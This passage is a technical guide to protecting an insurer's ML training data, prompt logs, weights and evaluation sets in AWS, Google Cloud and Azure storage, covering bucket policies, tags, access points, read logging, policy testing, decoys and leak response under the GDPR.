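The insurer now knows which roles should read its training data, prompt logs, weights and evaluation set. To enforce this, it can give each kind of content its own bucket or account. Or it can keep one store and write object-level policy, meaning access rules that distinguish objects by name, label or kind.

### Separate stores or finer rules

Keeping model weights and notebooks in separate accounts limits the damage from a mistake. If an administrator lets a notebook's role read every bucket in its account, the role can read any weights stored there, even in a dedicated bucket, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) confirms. The role can't read weights in another account unless that account grants it access.

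| | One account for each kind | One bucket for each kind, same account | One bucket with finer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role can read every bucket in its account | Exposes one kind | Exposes every kind, unless a deny or a key stops it | Exposes every kind, unless a deny or a key stops it |
| Someone makes a mistake in a bucket policy | Exposes one kind | Exposes one kind | May expose every kind |
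| Limits on AWS | Each account has its own quotas | 10,000 buckets by default | No limit on objects |
| Cost | Staff time to set up and run accounts | First 2,000 buckets free, then a small monthly fee | Staff time to maintain rules and labels |
| What a reviewer must read | Policies in a small account, and grants to other accounts | Bucket policies and every identity policy in the account | The same, plus labels and who may change them |

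Bucket quotas used to be a reason to share buckets. An insurer with twelve teams, five kinds of content, and separate test and production stores would need 120 buckets, more than AWS's old default of 100. AWS (2024) raised the default to 10,000 and now grants up to a million on request. It also suggests giving individual datasets their own buckets. According to AWS's *General purpose bucket quotas, limitations, and restrictions*, buckets also have no maximum size, so quotas are now rarely a reason to share them.

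The better argument for one store is that separation takes work. Experiment trackers and notebooks save the full locations of files, so moving a file breaks every reference to it. Someone has to set up networking, billing and logs for a new account, while a new project in a shared bucket may only need a label. Some rules also depend on a file's status, which changes. If only released models may go to customers, relabeling a model when it is released is easier than moving it to another bucket.

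An S3 bucket policy can deny access to one prefix even if other policies allow it. Google Cloud doesn't offer deny policies for buckets or folders, and in Azure, permissions from different levels add up. On those two platforms, a broad grant at a higher level applies to every prefix in the store, so separate projects or storage accounts are more useful there.

The insurer should probably use both approaches. Raw prompt logs, weights and evaluation answers should have their own accounts because leaks of them are hard to undo. Finer rules can then separate the teams within each account, and may be enough on their own for less sensitive projects.

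### Rules based on names

The simplest rule in S3 matches objects by prefix. A statement whose resource is `arn:aws:s3:::claims-ml/datasets/claims/*` covers every object in the `claims-ml` bucket whose name begins with `datasets/claims/`.

Listing needs its own rule because it is an action on the bucket, not on an object. The condition `s3:prefix` requires requests to specify a particular prefix. AWS's *Bucket policy examples using condition keys* (2026) includes a policy that lets a user list only names with the prefix `projects`, with a deny that stops broader grants from widening this access. The insurer needs to change this example before copying it, because it compares the whole string. A request for `projects/2026/` fails, and a request for `projects` also returns names such as `projects-confidential/plan.pdf`. Matching the pattern `projects/*` fixes both problems. The rule should also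 cover `s3:ListBucketVersions`, the separate permission to list old versions.

A name rule can also restrict copying. S3 can require that anything a role writes is a copy of an object under a given prefix. The insurer could use this to make sure the job that prepares files for its labelling vendor copies only from the cleaned logs.

On Google Cloud, an administrator can turn an existing prefix into a managed folder and grant roles on it without moving any files. The folder's name must end in a slash, so a grant on `runs/` doesn't also cover `runs-old/`. Managed folders can nest up to 15 levels deep, but grants on an inner folder can only add to the access given by the folders above it. Someone who can read `runs/` can also read `runs/0412/eval/`, whatever the settings on the inner folder.

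A Google Cloud grant can also include a condition that tests the object's name. Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* strongly recommends testing the resource type in the same condition. The security vendor Native warns that access control lists on individual objects can still let in people whom the condition should exclude. Uniform bucket-level access, which managed folders require, disables those lists.

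Azure role assignments, which give someone a role over a resource, can include conditions. Microsoft says a condition can test attributes such as the container's name and the object's path or prefix. Some Azure storage accounts have a hierarchical namespace, with real folders. Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage* warns that in these accounts, someone who can rename a file can get access to it by moving it to a path they are allowed to read. The insurer would therefore have to restrict renaming too.

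### Rules based on labels

A label rule compares the reader with the object. In S3, an object can carry tags such as `team=claims`, and AWS's *Tagging and access control policies* explains how a policy can test them before allowing a read. If roles have tags too, one condition can serve every team:

```
"StringEquals": { "s3:ExistingObjectTag/team": "${aws:PrincipalTag/team}" }
```

AWS fills in the right side of the condition with the requester's tag. A role tagged `team=fraud` can access files with the same tag, and adding another team requires no new policy. AWS's *How to scale your authorization needs by using attribute-based access control*, a post last updated in 2021, describes a setup that takes each person's tags from the company directory at login, so a single role can give four people four different levels of access.

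An S3 policy can use an object's existing tags to decide who may read it, but not who may overwrite or delete it. To prevent model weights from being overwritten, a policy can require conditional writes, which fail if the object's name is already in use.

Since November 2025, AWS has also supported rules based on a bucket's own tags. Checking 120 bucket tags is much easier than checking 3.1 million object tags. AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that an administrator must enable these rules for each bucket, and that doing so blocks an older method of tagging. AWS therefore recommends first checking the logs for programs that use the older method.

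Azure can grant access to a file based on whether its tag matches a security attribute of the user. In Microsoft's *Allow read access to blobs based on tags and custom security attributes*, readers get the Storage Blob Data Reader role. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends Storage Blob Data Owner for conditions on tags because it includes permissions to work with tags. The Reader role is better for people who only read, since an owner could change the tags meant to restrict their own access. Tags don't work in accounts with a hierarchical namespace, so access conditions in a data lake of that kind have to use paths.

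Azure's tags can also be missing or out of date. Copying a file doesn't copy its tags by default, and changing the tags on the current file doesn't change those on its snapshots and earlier versions. If the insurer finds names in a log tagged `cleaned` and changes the tag to `raw`, the old versions are still tagged `cleaned`, so analysts with permission to read old versions can still open them.

Google Cloud has labels called object contexts, which stay with a file when someone copies it. Google Cloud's *Use object contexts* presents them as a way to classify data and track processing. They suit the inventory, but managed folders are safer for controlling access.

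### Access points and short-lived credentials

An S3 access point is an additional address for a bucket, with its own policy. The insurer could give each team an access point, replacing a long bucket policy with twelve short ones. Both the access point and the bucket must permit a request, according to AWS's *Configuring IAM policies for using access points*. AWS allows 10,000 access points per account in each Region, each with a policy of up to 20 KB (*Access points naming rules, restrictions, and limitations*).

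AWS recommends that the bucket policy allow any request that arrives through one of the account's access points, with the access point policies controlling those requests. This doesn't make all access depend on those policies, because the statement is only an allow, and a role with a broad identity policy can still access the bucket directly. The insurer needs to add a deny for requests that don't come through an access point. It should also let very few people create access points or edit their policies, because anyone who can do both could give themselves access.

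AWS's *Amazon S3 Access Points now support tags for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2025) announced tags on access points, which can reduce the number of policy edits. According to AWS's *Using tags with S3 Access Points for general purpose buckets*, if an identity policy tests `aws:ResourceTag`, both the access point and the bucket must have the tag. The condition `s3:AccessPointTag` tests only the access point.

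A data catalogue, which lists a company's datasets and their owners, can issue access itself. A reader asks for a dataset, the catalogue checks its grants, and the reader receives temporary credentials for that dataset only. S3 Access Grants does this for buckets without being a full catalogue. AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* sets out the steps:

1. An administrator registers a location, such as a bucket, and links it to a role that can read and write there.
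2. The administrator grants a person, group or role access to a bucket, prefix or single object within that location.
3. A program asks for access, and the service looks for a matching grant.
4. The service uses the location's role to create credentials that cover only what the grant allows. They last an hour by default and can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

A stolen S3 Access Grants credential stops working within 12 hours. Deleting a grant probably won't cancel credentials that the service has already issued, though. A training run that lasts three days has to keep requesting new credentials. AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations* lists a generous limit of 100,000 grants per account in each Region.

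The weak point is the role that the grants rely on. AWS recommends registering one location that covers every bucket in the Region, with one role that can access them all. Anyone who can create grants can then give access to any of those buckets, and anyone who can use the role directly can access them without a grant. Registering the most sensitive buckets separately, each with its own role, would be safer.

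### Separate encryption keys

Encrypting each kind of content with a different key adds a check that doesn't depend on names or labels, because AWS also requires the key's own policy to allow access. That policy should name the roles that can use the key. If it leaves the decision to identity policies, the broad grants in those policies apply again.

Roles that only write need access to the encryption key too. Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a blog post, points out that each step of an upload to an encrypted bucket is authorised separately. S3 also requires permission to decrypt when a program uploads a large file, such as a checkpoint, in parts. A training job that should only write checkpoints therefore has permission to decrypt them, and only the S3 policy stops it from reading them back.

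### A policy for one bucket

Suppose a team of six at the insurer trains a model to check repair invoices. It keeps everything in one bucket, `repairs-ai`, because separate accounts would be too much work for a small project. It has five roles in the same account:

- `train` reads the training data.
- `review` reads the prompt logs.
- `release` checks finished weights and labels them `status=released`.
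- `serve` runs the model and should read only released weights.
- `grade` reads the evaluation set.

All five roles still have an old identity policy that allows every S3 action on every bucket. Only an explicit deny can restrict them, so the bucket's policy consists of denies:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "Training", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
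      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/training/*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/train" } } },

    { "Sid": "Logs", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/logs/*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/review" } } },

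    { "Sid": "Weights", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/weights/*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn": [
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serve",
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/release" ] } } },

    { "Sid": "Evaluation", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
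      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/eval/*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/grade" } } },

    { "Sid": "Released", "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serve" },
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/weights/*",
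      "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": {
        "s3:ExistingObjectTag/status": "released" } } },

    { "Sid": "Names", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:ListBucketVersions"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai",
      "Condition": { "StringNotLike": { "s3:prefix": "training/*" } } },

    { "Sid": "Labels", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:PutObjectTagging", "s3:PutObjectVersionTagging",
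        "s3:DeleteObjectTagging", "s3:DeleteObjectVersionTagging"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::repairs-ai/*",
      "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/release" } } }
  ]
}
```

The first four statements each deny reads of one prefix to everyone except the roles listed. Now consider four requests:

- A: `train` reads `training/invoices.parquet`.
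- B: `train` reads `eval/answers.json`.
- C: `serve` asks for a list of names that begin with `weights/`.
- D: `serve` tries to label `weights/0413/model.safetensors`, an unreleased model, as released.

| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | `train` is exempt | Other prefix | Not a read | Not a read |
| Logs | Other prefix | Other prefix | Not a read | Not a read |
| Weights | Other prefix | Other prefix | Not a read | Not a read |
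| Evaluation | Other prefix | **Deny** | Not a read | Not a read |
| Released | Other role | Other role | Not a read | Not a read |
| Names | Not a listing | Not a listing | **Deny** | Not a listing |
| Labels | Not a label change | Not a label change | Not a label change | **Deny** |
| Result | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Denied |

Request A succeeds because no statement denies it and the old identity policy allows it. Request B comes from the careless training job that collects test answers, and the deny statement blocks it even though the old policy allows it. `serve` doesn't need the listing in request C because the team's tracker gives it the exact name of the model to load.

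If request D had succeeded, `serve` could then have read the unreleased model. The same statement also stops a role from uploading a file with the label already attached, because S3 requires the tagging permission for that. `serve` can't read a file with no label, because `StringNotEquals` treats a missing label as different from `released`.

The policy doesn't yet make the bucket safe. No statement covers files saved under `tmp/`, so all five roles can read them through the old grant. The roles can also still delete and overwrite files. Worst of all, "every S3 action" includes changing the bucket's policy, so `serve` could remove the denies. The team therefore has to replace the old identity policy with narrow ones. The one for `train` would let it read and list `training/` and write new files to `weights/`.

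### How these rules fail

Tags don't protect data from people who can change them, and copying a sample policy can easily give people that ability. One of AWS's sample policies is supposed to limit users to a list of approved tag names. It uses the operator `ForAnyValue`, which accepts a request if at least one name is on the list, so a user can add an unapproved tag such as `status` as long as she also sets an approved one such as `Owner`. AWS's *Using tags with S3 general purpose buckets* describes another policy as letting people change a bucket's tags only if their own project matches the bucket's. The printed policy doesn't check for a match, so anyone who has it can set the `project` tag on any bucket, which may give them access to the contents.

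Removing a label can bypass a policy as effectively as changing one. Writing tags to an S3 object replaces the whole existing set, so a person with permission to set only `Owner` can erase `confidential`. If the policy blocks only files marked confidential, anyone with an ordinary grant can then read the file. Policies should therefore deny access to files that lack a sensitivity label. AWS's 2021 post includes a deny statement for this, but it names the condition `aws:ExistingObjectTag`, while the documentation uses `s3:ExistingObjectTag`, so the statement as printed would probably never apply.

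Object names are harder to hide than contents because a rule based on tags usually doesn't affect listings. In Microsoft's *Add a role assignment condition to restrict access to blobs*, the sample condition exempts listing from the tag check. Google Cloud warns against putting personal information in the names of managed folders because those names appear in URLs and listings. A name such as `logs/complaint-jane-smith.json` links Jane Smith to a complaint even for someone who can't open the file, so run numbers or random IDs are better choices for names.

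A broad grant elsewhere is a common reason a careful rule has no effect. Microsoft gives the example of a user who has the same role twice, with a condition on a storage account and without one on the whole subscription. The second assignment gives her unrestricted access. Microsoft recommends applying the same conditions at every level, which requires finding every assignment first.

Azure checks these conditions only when a role assignment authorises the request. The storage account's shared key opens everything without this check. Signed links made with that key also bypass the conditions, as do access lists on files and folders in accounts with a hierarchical namespace. Azure does check the conditions for user delegation links. Writing conditions for an account makes little sense until the insurer has disabled the account's shared key.

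### Artifact servers that bypass the reader's limits

Suppose the repairs team now installs an MLflow server that fetches files for its users, and runs it under a role called `tracker`. The server can't open anything under the four prefixes because no statement exempts `tracker`. Somebody fixes this by exempting `tracker` from the restrictions on all four. From then on, anyone who can log in to the server may be able to download the evaluation answers, even if the bucket's policy denies access to their own role, because the policy checks only the server's role when the server fetches a file.

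The same thing happens with any service that reads under its own identity, including a search tool or a labelling screen. The team has several ways to fix it:

- Give the server less. Most people open a tracker to compare scores, which MLflow keeps in its database. If nobody downloads weights through the web page, `tracker` doesn't need to read them.
- Let clients fetch the files under their own roles, which works well if those roles are narrow.
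- Run a separate server for each kind of content, each with its own role. This is simple to review but inconvenient for people who want to see a whole run in one place.
- Have the server request a narrower session for each download. It checks who has logged in, then asks AWS for temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only the files this person may read.

With the last method, AWS enforces the limit even if later code requests the wrong file. But the server still chooses the session policy, so AWS would not catch a mistake in the server's login check, and an intruder who controls the server can use all of its role's permissions. For weights and evaluation answers, direct access under narrow roles is safer.

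### Organisation-wide denies and network limits

A second layer should stop mistakes in the policies above. AWS has two kinds of organisation-wide limit. Service control policies apply to the principals in an account, and resource control policies apply to its resources.

The difference matters when one side of a request is outside the company. Suppose someone at the insurer adds a stranger's account to a bucket policy by mistake. A resource control policy that denies outsiders access to the insurer's buckets will block the stranger. A service control policy won't, because the stranger's role isn't in the insurer's organisation. If an employee's notebook tries to copy claims to a bucket in her private account, the insurer needs a service control policy, because that bucket is outside its organisation. AWS warns that blocking access to outside buckets can break AWS services that depend on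 buckets AWS owns, so the policy needs testing.

The insurer should also let only one administrative role edit the bucket's policy or put tags on roles, a restriction that AWS's 2021 post enforces with a service control policy. In `repairs-ai`, this would stop `serve` from removing the denies even before the team has cleaned up its old grant. Neither kind of policy applies to the organisation's management account, so the insurer should keep no data there.

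Google Cloud's deny policies attach to a project, a folder of projects, or the whole organisation. They can't target a managed folder, because their conditions can only check resource tags, which managed folders can't have. A company that wants to protect its weights with a deny policy should therefore put them in their own project, or at least in a bucket with its own tag.

Network limits mainly help against stolen credentials. If a bucket refuses requests from outside the company's private network, someone who finds a key on a public website can't use it to open the bucket from a home computer. In AWS, an access point can be configured to accept requests only from a private network, and a service control policy can require this setting for every new access point. The setting is permanent for each access point. A bucket policy can then refuse all object requests that don't come through these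 access points, though AWS advises checking first for the use of features that access points don't support, such as replication between Regions.

AWS removes network details from a request when one of its services calls another on the customer's behalf. A policy that denies requests based on their network can therefore block those services, and AWS recommends exempting them with the condition `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`. The policy will also block an outside supplier who has a valid signed link, so files for suppliers need a different bucket. It doesn't stop code in a notebook that runs inside the network.

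### Moving to the new policy without stopping jobs

The insurer can't just replace the policy on `claims-ml`, because nobody knows everything that depends on it. Suppose 48 roles (again an invented figure) have the bucket-wide grant.

1. Observe real reads. Record which role reads which prefix for at least 35 days, so that the record includes the end of a month. Ask the owners about quarterly and yearly jobs. The insurer finds that 19 of the 48 roles read nothing, and that 21 of the other 29 use only one or two prefixes.

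2. Draft the rules. Start with each pair of role and prefix in the record, and ask the owner whether the job needs it. Some of these reads should stop. If the fine-tuning job has been reading `runs/*/eval/`, a policy generated automatically from the record would make that mistake permanent.

3. Try the rules on one team. Give it new roles that have only the new grants. If the team instead adds the new grants to its old role, the old one will allow every request and the trial will prove nothing. Editing a shared role is risky for another reason, since AWS notes that a change affects every workspace and user that runs under it. An access point is useful here because its restrictions apply only to requests made through it, and all the other teams' jobs continue as before.

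4. Fix what breaks. S3 reports "access denied" for a missing file if the role isn't allowed to list the bucket. A job that checks whether an earlier checkpoint exists may therefore fail in a new way, although its permissions are correct. It may need permission to list its own prefix.

5. Switch the other teams one at a time. Change a scheduled job's role between runs, and never during one. Keep the old roles for two weeks, and name someone who can switch a job back quickly.

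6. Remove the old grant. First deny the old roles access to the bucket for one working day, which an administrator can undo in a minute. If nothing important stops, delete the grants. It's worth keeping the bucket's own denies, in case someone later attaches another broad policy.

7. Give every exception an end date. The bucket's denies apply to a temporary role too, so it has to appear in their lists of exempt roles. The date can then go in the allow, in the temporary role's identity policy:

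```
"Condition": { "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-19T17:00:00Z" } }
```

After that moment no policy allows the request, so it fails even if everyone has forgotten the exception, provided the temporary role has no other grant that covers the files. Azure's conditions can also limit reads to a range of dates. If a team renews the same exception every month, the insurer should consider making it part of the regular policy.

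A team moving an Azure workspace from the shared key to people's own identities should follow the same order and disable the key last. Microsoft's instructions for returning a workspace to the key if something breaks include a step that disables key access on the storage account. That appears to be a mistake, because the workspace would need the key again.

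## Logging reads, testing the policy and responding to a leak

The insurer's new rules for `claims-ml` may contain mistakes, and someone may have copied files before the rules took effect. To check for either, the insurer needs a record of who read which object. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure don't keep one unless the customer sets it up.

### Which log records a read

CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs requests to an account, can record reads and writes of single objects, which it calls "data events". Trails, which deliver the logs to a bucket, leave out data events by default, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*.

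CloudTrail's Event history page shows the last 90 days of activity for free, but AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* explains that data events, such as object reads, never appear there, even with logging on. An empty history therefore doesn't mean that nobody read the files, and an investigator has to query the delivered logs instead.

Google Cloud records reads, listings and copies in its Data Access audit logs, which are also off by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists several gaps in them. The logs never record reads of public objects, so an owner who wants to know who used a bucket that was open to everyone needs a separate feature called usage logs. When a logged-in user downloads a file in a browser outside Google's console, the entry lacks the user's name and network address. An administrator can also exempt chosen accounts, according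 to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, so a reviewer should check the exemptions first. When somebody copies an object, the entry for the read includes the destination bucket, which is very useful after a leak.

Azure stores no read logs until an administrator creates a diagnostic setting, as Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains. The setting must include the category `StorageRead`. How well the log identifies a reader depends on the credential. According to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*, the log records the requester's identity for people and applications that sign in as themselves. For an account key or a link signed with one, it records the network address and a hash of the credential. If the insurer has found the leaked link, it should be able to calculate the same hash and search the log for every request made with that link.

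The logs belong in a separate account, where the research roles can't delete them. They also need to go back far enough to cover a long exposure. The link that Microsoft published with its models worked for nearly three years, so 90 days of logs would have covered only a small part of that time.

### Finding the person behind a role

Suppose the log shows that the role `medical-training` read 900 medical reports at 02:10. 120 people, 30 scheduled jobs and an agent can use that role. The network address belongs to a cloud machine, which doesn't narrow the search much if all the notebooks and jobs run on the same network.

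To identify the reader, an investigator has to connect several records. The read log identifies the role session. The notebook or job service may show what was running in that session, and the service's history may show who started it or last changed its script. If the agent was running, only its own log can show whose question it was answering. When several people use the agent at once, that log can't show whose question led to a particular read unless each question has an ID that also appears in the read log.

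The insurer has to arrange these connections before a leak. The simplest way is to give each job its own role, or at least a session name that includes the run number. On Google Cloud, a program can attach up to four labels to a request, such as a job name and a user ID, which Google writes to the log. A malicious program could supply false labels, so labels are more useful for honest mistakes than for theft.

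Labels are more reliable in signed links because the signature covers them. If each supplier's link has a different label, the log shows whose link a stranger used.

### What read logs cost

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, according to AWS's price list. If one pass over the training data reads ten million objects, the charge is

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $10,

plus storage for the log. A hundred such passes cost $1,000. Each additional copy of the log costs the same again, so a company that logs one bucket through both an account's trail and an organisation-wide trail pays twice. Five-minute summaries add $3 per pass, and so does each type of automatic anomaly analysis.

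The charge depends on the number of requests, and a program that fetches a large file in 50 pieces makes 50. If the team packs the ten million files into 10,000 larger ones and reads each in one request, a pass costs one cent. The log then shows that someone opened a packed file, but not which of its thousand records they wanted.

Most training runs that read ten million objects cost far more than the ten dollars needed to log those reads. A team that still finds this too expensive could skip logging for public datasets and log every read of prompt logs, weights, evaluation answers and customer data.

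### Testing with real requests

A policy that looks right can still fail, so the insurer should test it by trying to read files. In `repairs-ai`, the bucket used by the team that checks repair invoices, the insurer could put a harmless text file under each prefix and have every role request every file. It needs two files under `weights/`, one labelled as released and one not.

| Role | `training/` | `logs/` | `weights/`, released | `weights/`, unreleased | `eval/` |
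|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `train` | Read | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| `review` | Denied | Read | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| `release` | Denied | Denied | Read | Read | Denied |
| `serve` | Denied | Denied | Read | Denied | Denied |
| `grade` | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied | Read |
| No credentials | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |

Six of the 30 reads should succeed. Without them, a policy that blocks everybody would pass the test. They also show that the test files exist. S3 can return the same error for a missing file as for a denied read, so a misspelled name could otherwise look like a successful denial.

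1. Run each test as a real job, under the role and on the network that the role normally uses. A policy simulator is good for checking a draft, but a real request also has to pass the encryption key's policy and any network limits.
2. Try the other ways in. Each role should also attempt to list the bucket, fetch an old version, overwrite a test file and change its label.
3. Log in to the experiment tracker as an ordinary user and ask for the same files. Do the same with any agent or search tool that reads the bucket.
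4. Repeat the tests after every change to a policy, role, key or label, and also every night, since an administrator elsewhere may change an identity policy without telling the bucket's owner. Wait several minutes after a change, because cloud providers don't apply new permissions everywhere at once.
5. Every three months, compare the access that people have with the access they used.

A single test program that can act as all five roles could, in effect, read the whole bucket. It is safer to schedule a separate small job under each role and to require a second person's approval for changes to the test code.

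For the comparison in step 5, suppose the insurer starts recording names and finds that 14 of the 120 people who can use `medical-training` did so in 90 days. It can ask the other 106 whether they need the role for yearly work, then remove most of them from it. The log doesn't show whether the 14 should have had access, so their managers still have to decide.

### Decoy objects

A decoy is a file that no job has a reason to open, so any read of it is worth investigating. The insurer could mix 20 files of invented customers with the 4,200 real ones in `datasets/claims/`. If someone copies *k* of the 4,220 files at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy is roughly

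1 − (1 − *k* ÷ 4,220)²⁰.

The chance of copying at least one decoy is 38% for 100 files and more than 99% for 1,000. Decoys are therefore good at catching people who copy in bulk, but unlikely to catch someone who wants one particular file.

An attractive name seems to make a decoy file slightly more likely to be downloaded. In the 2022 experiment by Izhikevich and colleagues, visitors to the public decoy buckets downloaded a fake client list 160 times, more than any other file, but they downloaded an empty file called README2 112 times. Many of them probably took whatever was there, though a curious employee may be more selective.

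Decoys work only if reads are logged, and they don't detect someone who only lists object names. They should contain no real people's data and no working credentials. The insurer should leave them out of its lists of approved datasets, so that a properly written training job never opens one. If a job opens one because it reads everything under a prefix, the insurer should fix the job, since it could collect test answers the same way.

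Backup and scanning programs read everything, including the decoys. If their roles were completely exempt from the alarm, an intruder who stole the backup role could read the decoys without setting it off, so the exemption should cover only reads made from the usual machines during scheduled hours.

### False alarms from training jobs

A training run and a theft look much alike in the read log. Three passes over 4,200 claims files make 12,600 reads, perhaps within an hour. An alarm set at 10,000 reads goes off at every run, and staff will soon ignore it. If they raise the limit to 100,000, a thief can copy the whole set 23 times without setting it off.

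A baseline for each job works better because the insurer can calculate a run's expected reads by multiplying the number of files in its approved dataset by the number of passes. The alarm can go off if the job makes 10% more reads than expected or opens any file outside the dataset. One extra copy of the claims files would add 33%. Runs that crash and restart also repeat some reads, so the alarm has to account for restarts.

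AWS sells automatic detection of unusual request and error rates. For management events, such as policy changes, it calculates the baseline from the previous 28 days, according to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*. A baseline that short will often miss a quarterly job, so the job looks unusual each time it runs. If a thief was already active during the baseline period, the thief's later reads can look normal. Adapters still need a separate alarm for unexpected readers, because copying one may take only a single request.

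### Responding to a leak

Suppose that at 14:00 on a Friday, a researcher emails the insurer about an access key in a public notebook. By 17:00, the insurer has confirmed that the key works and can read all of `claims-ml`.

1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the read logs, the bucket's policy and the key's permissions and last-used date to an account that the key can't reach. Pause any rule that deletes old logs or old versions of objects. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, also puts preserving evidence before containment, in advice for companies whose data has ended up in a public AI app. But this step should take minutes, and if someone is still copying files, a second person should start step 2 at the same time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, as reported by Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls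 for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

2. **Revoke keys and links.** Disable the key instead of deleting it, so that its record remains available. Temporary credentials that someone obtained with the key may still work, so block sessions that began before the shutdown too. Then look for new users, keys and signed links that the intruder may have created.

3. **Close the grant.** Remove the permission that made the key so powerful, or the setting that made the bucket public. Clear any website cache that holds copies, and test again from outside.

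4. **Establish the period of exposure.** It begins when an outsider could first have read the files, which may be long before the report. For the notebook, the repository's history gives the date. For a public bucket, look for the policy change. AWS's Event history goes back 90 days for such changes, and Google Cloud always logs them. If the insurer can't find the start, it should use the date on which the key or bucket was created.

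5. **List the objects.** Include everything that the key could read at any time in that period. Today's object list leaves out the database exports that a team deleted last month, so old inventory reports are worth keeping.

6. **Determine what was read or changed.** Search the read logs for the key and for any sessions obtained with it. Compare model files with their signed hashes and other files with earlier versions. Look for unfamiliar files as well. In the experiment by Izhikevich and colleagues, strangers uploaded files within ten days to decoy buckets that let anyone write, and some of the files were malicious scripts.

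### What "no evidence of access" means

Companies often announce after a leak that they have found no evidence of access. As in the 302.ai case, how reassuring this is depends on the read logs. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that an outsider read the files, and *c* the chance that the logs would show it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*).

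Suppose *p* is 50%. If the logs catch 95% of such reads, an empty search lowers the probability to about 5%. Without read logs, *c* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

Even when read logs are off, Azure automatically counts requests and the volume of data sent, and breaks both down by type of credential. A large volume of anonymous traffic would be strong evidence that someone copied files from a public container. However, these figures don't show which files, and the volume includes traffic within Azure, such as the insurer's own jobs.

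If the insurer has logs of reads for only the last 60 days of a 200-day exposure, it can't rule out unauthorized reads during the first 140 days. Without logs, it is safest to treat every exposed object as copied. A public statement should give the period and the kinds of log that the company searched.

### What each kind of content needs

The insurer should first replace every password, key and link in the exposed files, including those in notebooks, job logs and prompts, because anyone who finds them can use them at once. It should start before it knows whether anyone read the files, then check whether anyone has used the old credentials.

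When training data or prompt logs leak, the main task is to work out whose information they contain and how to reach those people. This is easier for the claims table than for chats, where a customer may have described her neighbour's illness. Suppliers who had copies of the same files may need to know too.

The insurer should check the weights for tampering before the next job loads them. If a hash doesn't match, it should restore the last signed release and treat every machine that loaded the altered file as compromised. It should also assume that copies of the weights will persist, because nobody can prove that a thief has deleted them. A thief can test messages on a copy offline until one gets the model to approve a false claim, then send that message to the real website. Retraining may change how the model responds to the message, but having a person check payments is a better defence.

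The insurer should retire the evaluation questions, as it would after an internal leak, and mark every score from the exposed period as doubtful, even if the test looked sound when the team ran it.

### Notification under the GDPR

If the insurer does business in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the leak. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Altering claims records can therefore be a breach even if nobody copied them, and so can unauthorised access by an employee.

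Article 33 requires the company that decides how to use the data, called the controller, to notify its data protection authority "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, so it can carry out a short investigation first. The insurer confirmed on Friday at 17:00 that the key worked, so it has until Monday at 17:00, because weekend hours count toward the 72.

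The notification has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the measures taken. Few companies know all this within three days, and the GDPR lets them supply it in stages. A controller that notifies late must explain the delay. It also has to keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people concerned, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. Leaked medical letters would probably qualify. Exceptions apply if the data was unintelligible to whoever obtained it, if later measures have removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, in which case a public announcement can replace individual messages. Storage encryption doesn't qualify the insurer for the first exception, because the store decrypted the files for anyone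 who used the key.

A supplier that processes data for the insurer, such as its labelling vendor, must report a breach to the insurer without undue delay, and the contract should set a deadline in hours. The insurer should assess a leak of model weights separately, because a model that can repeat customers' letters may itself contain personal data.

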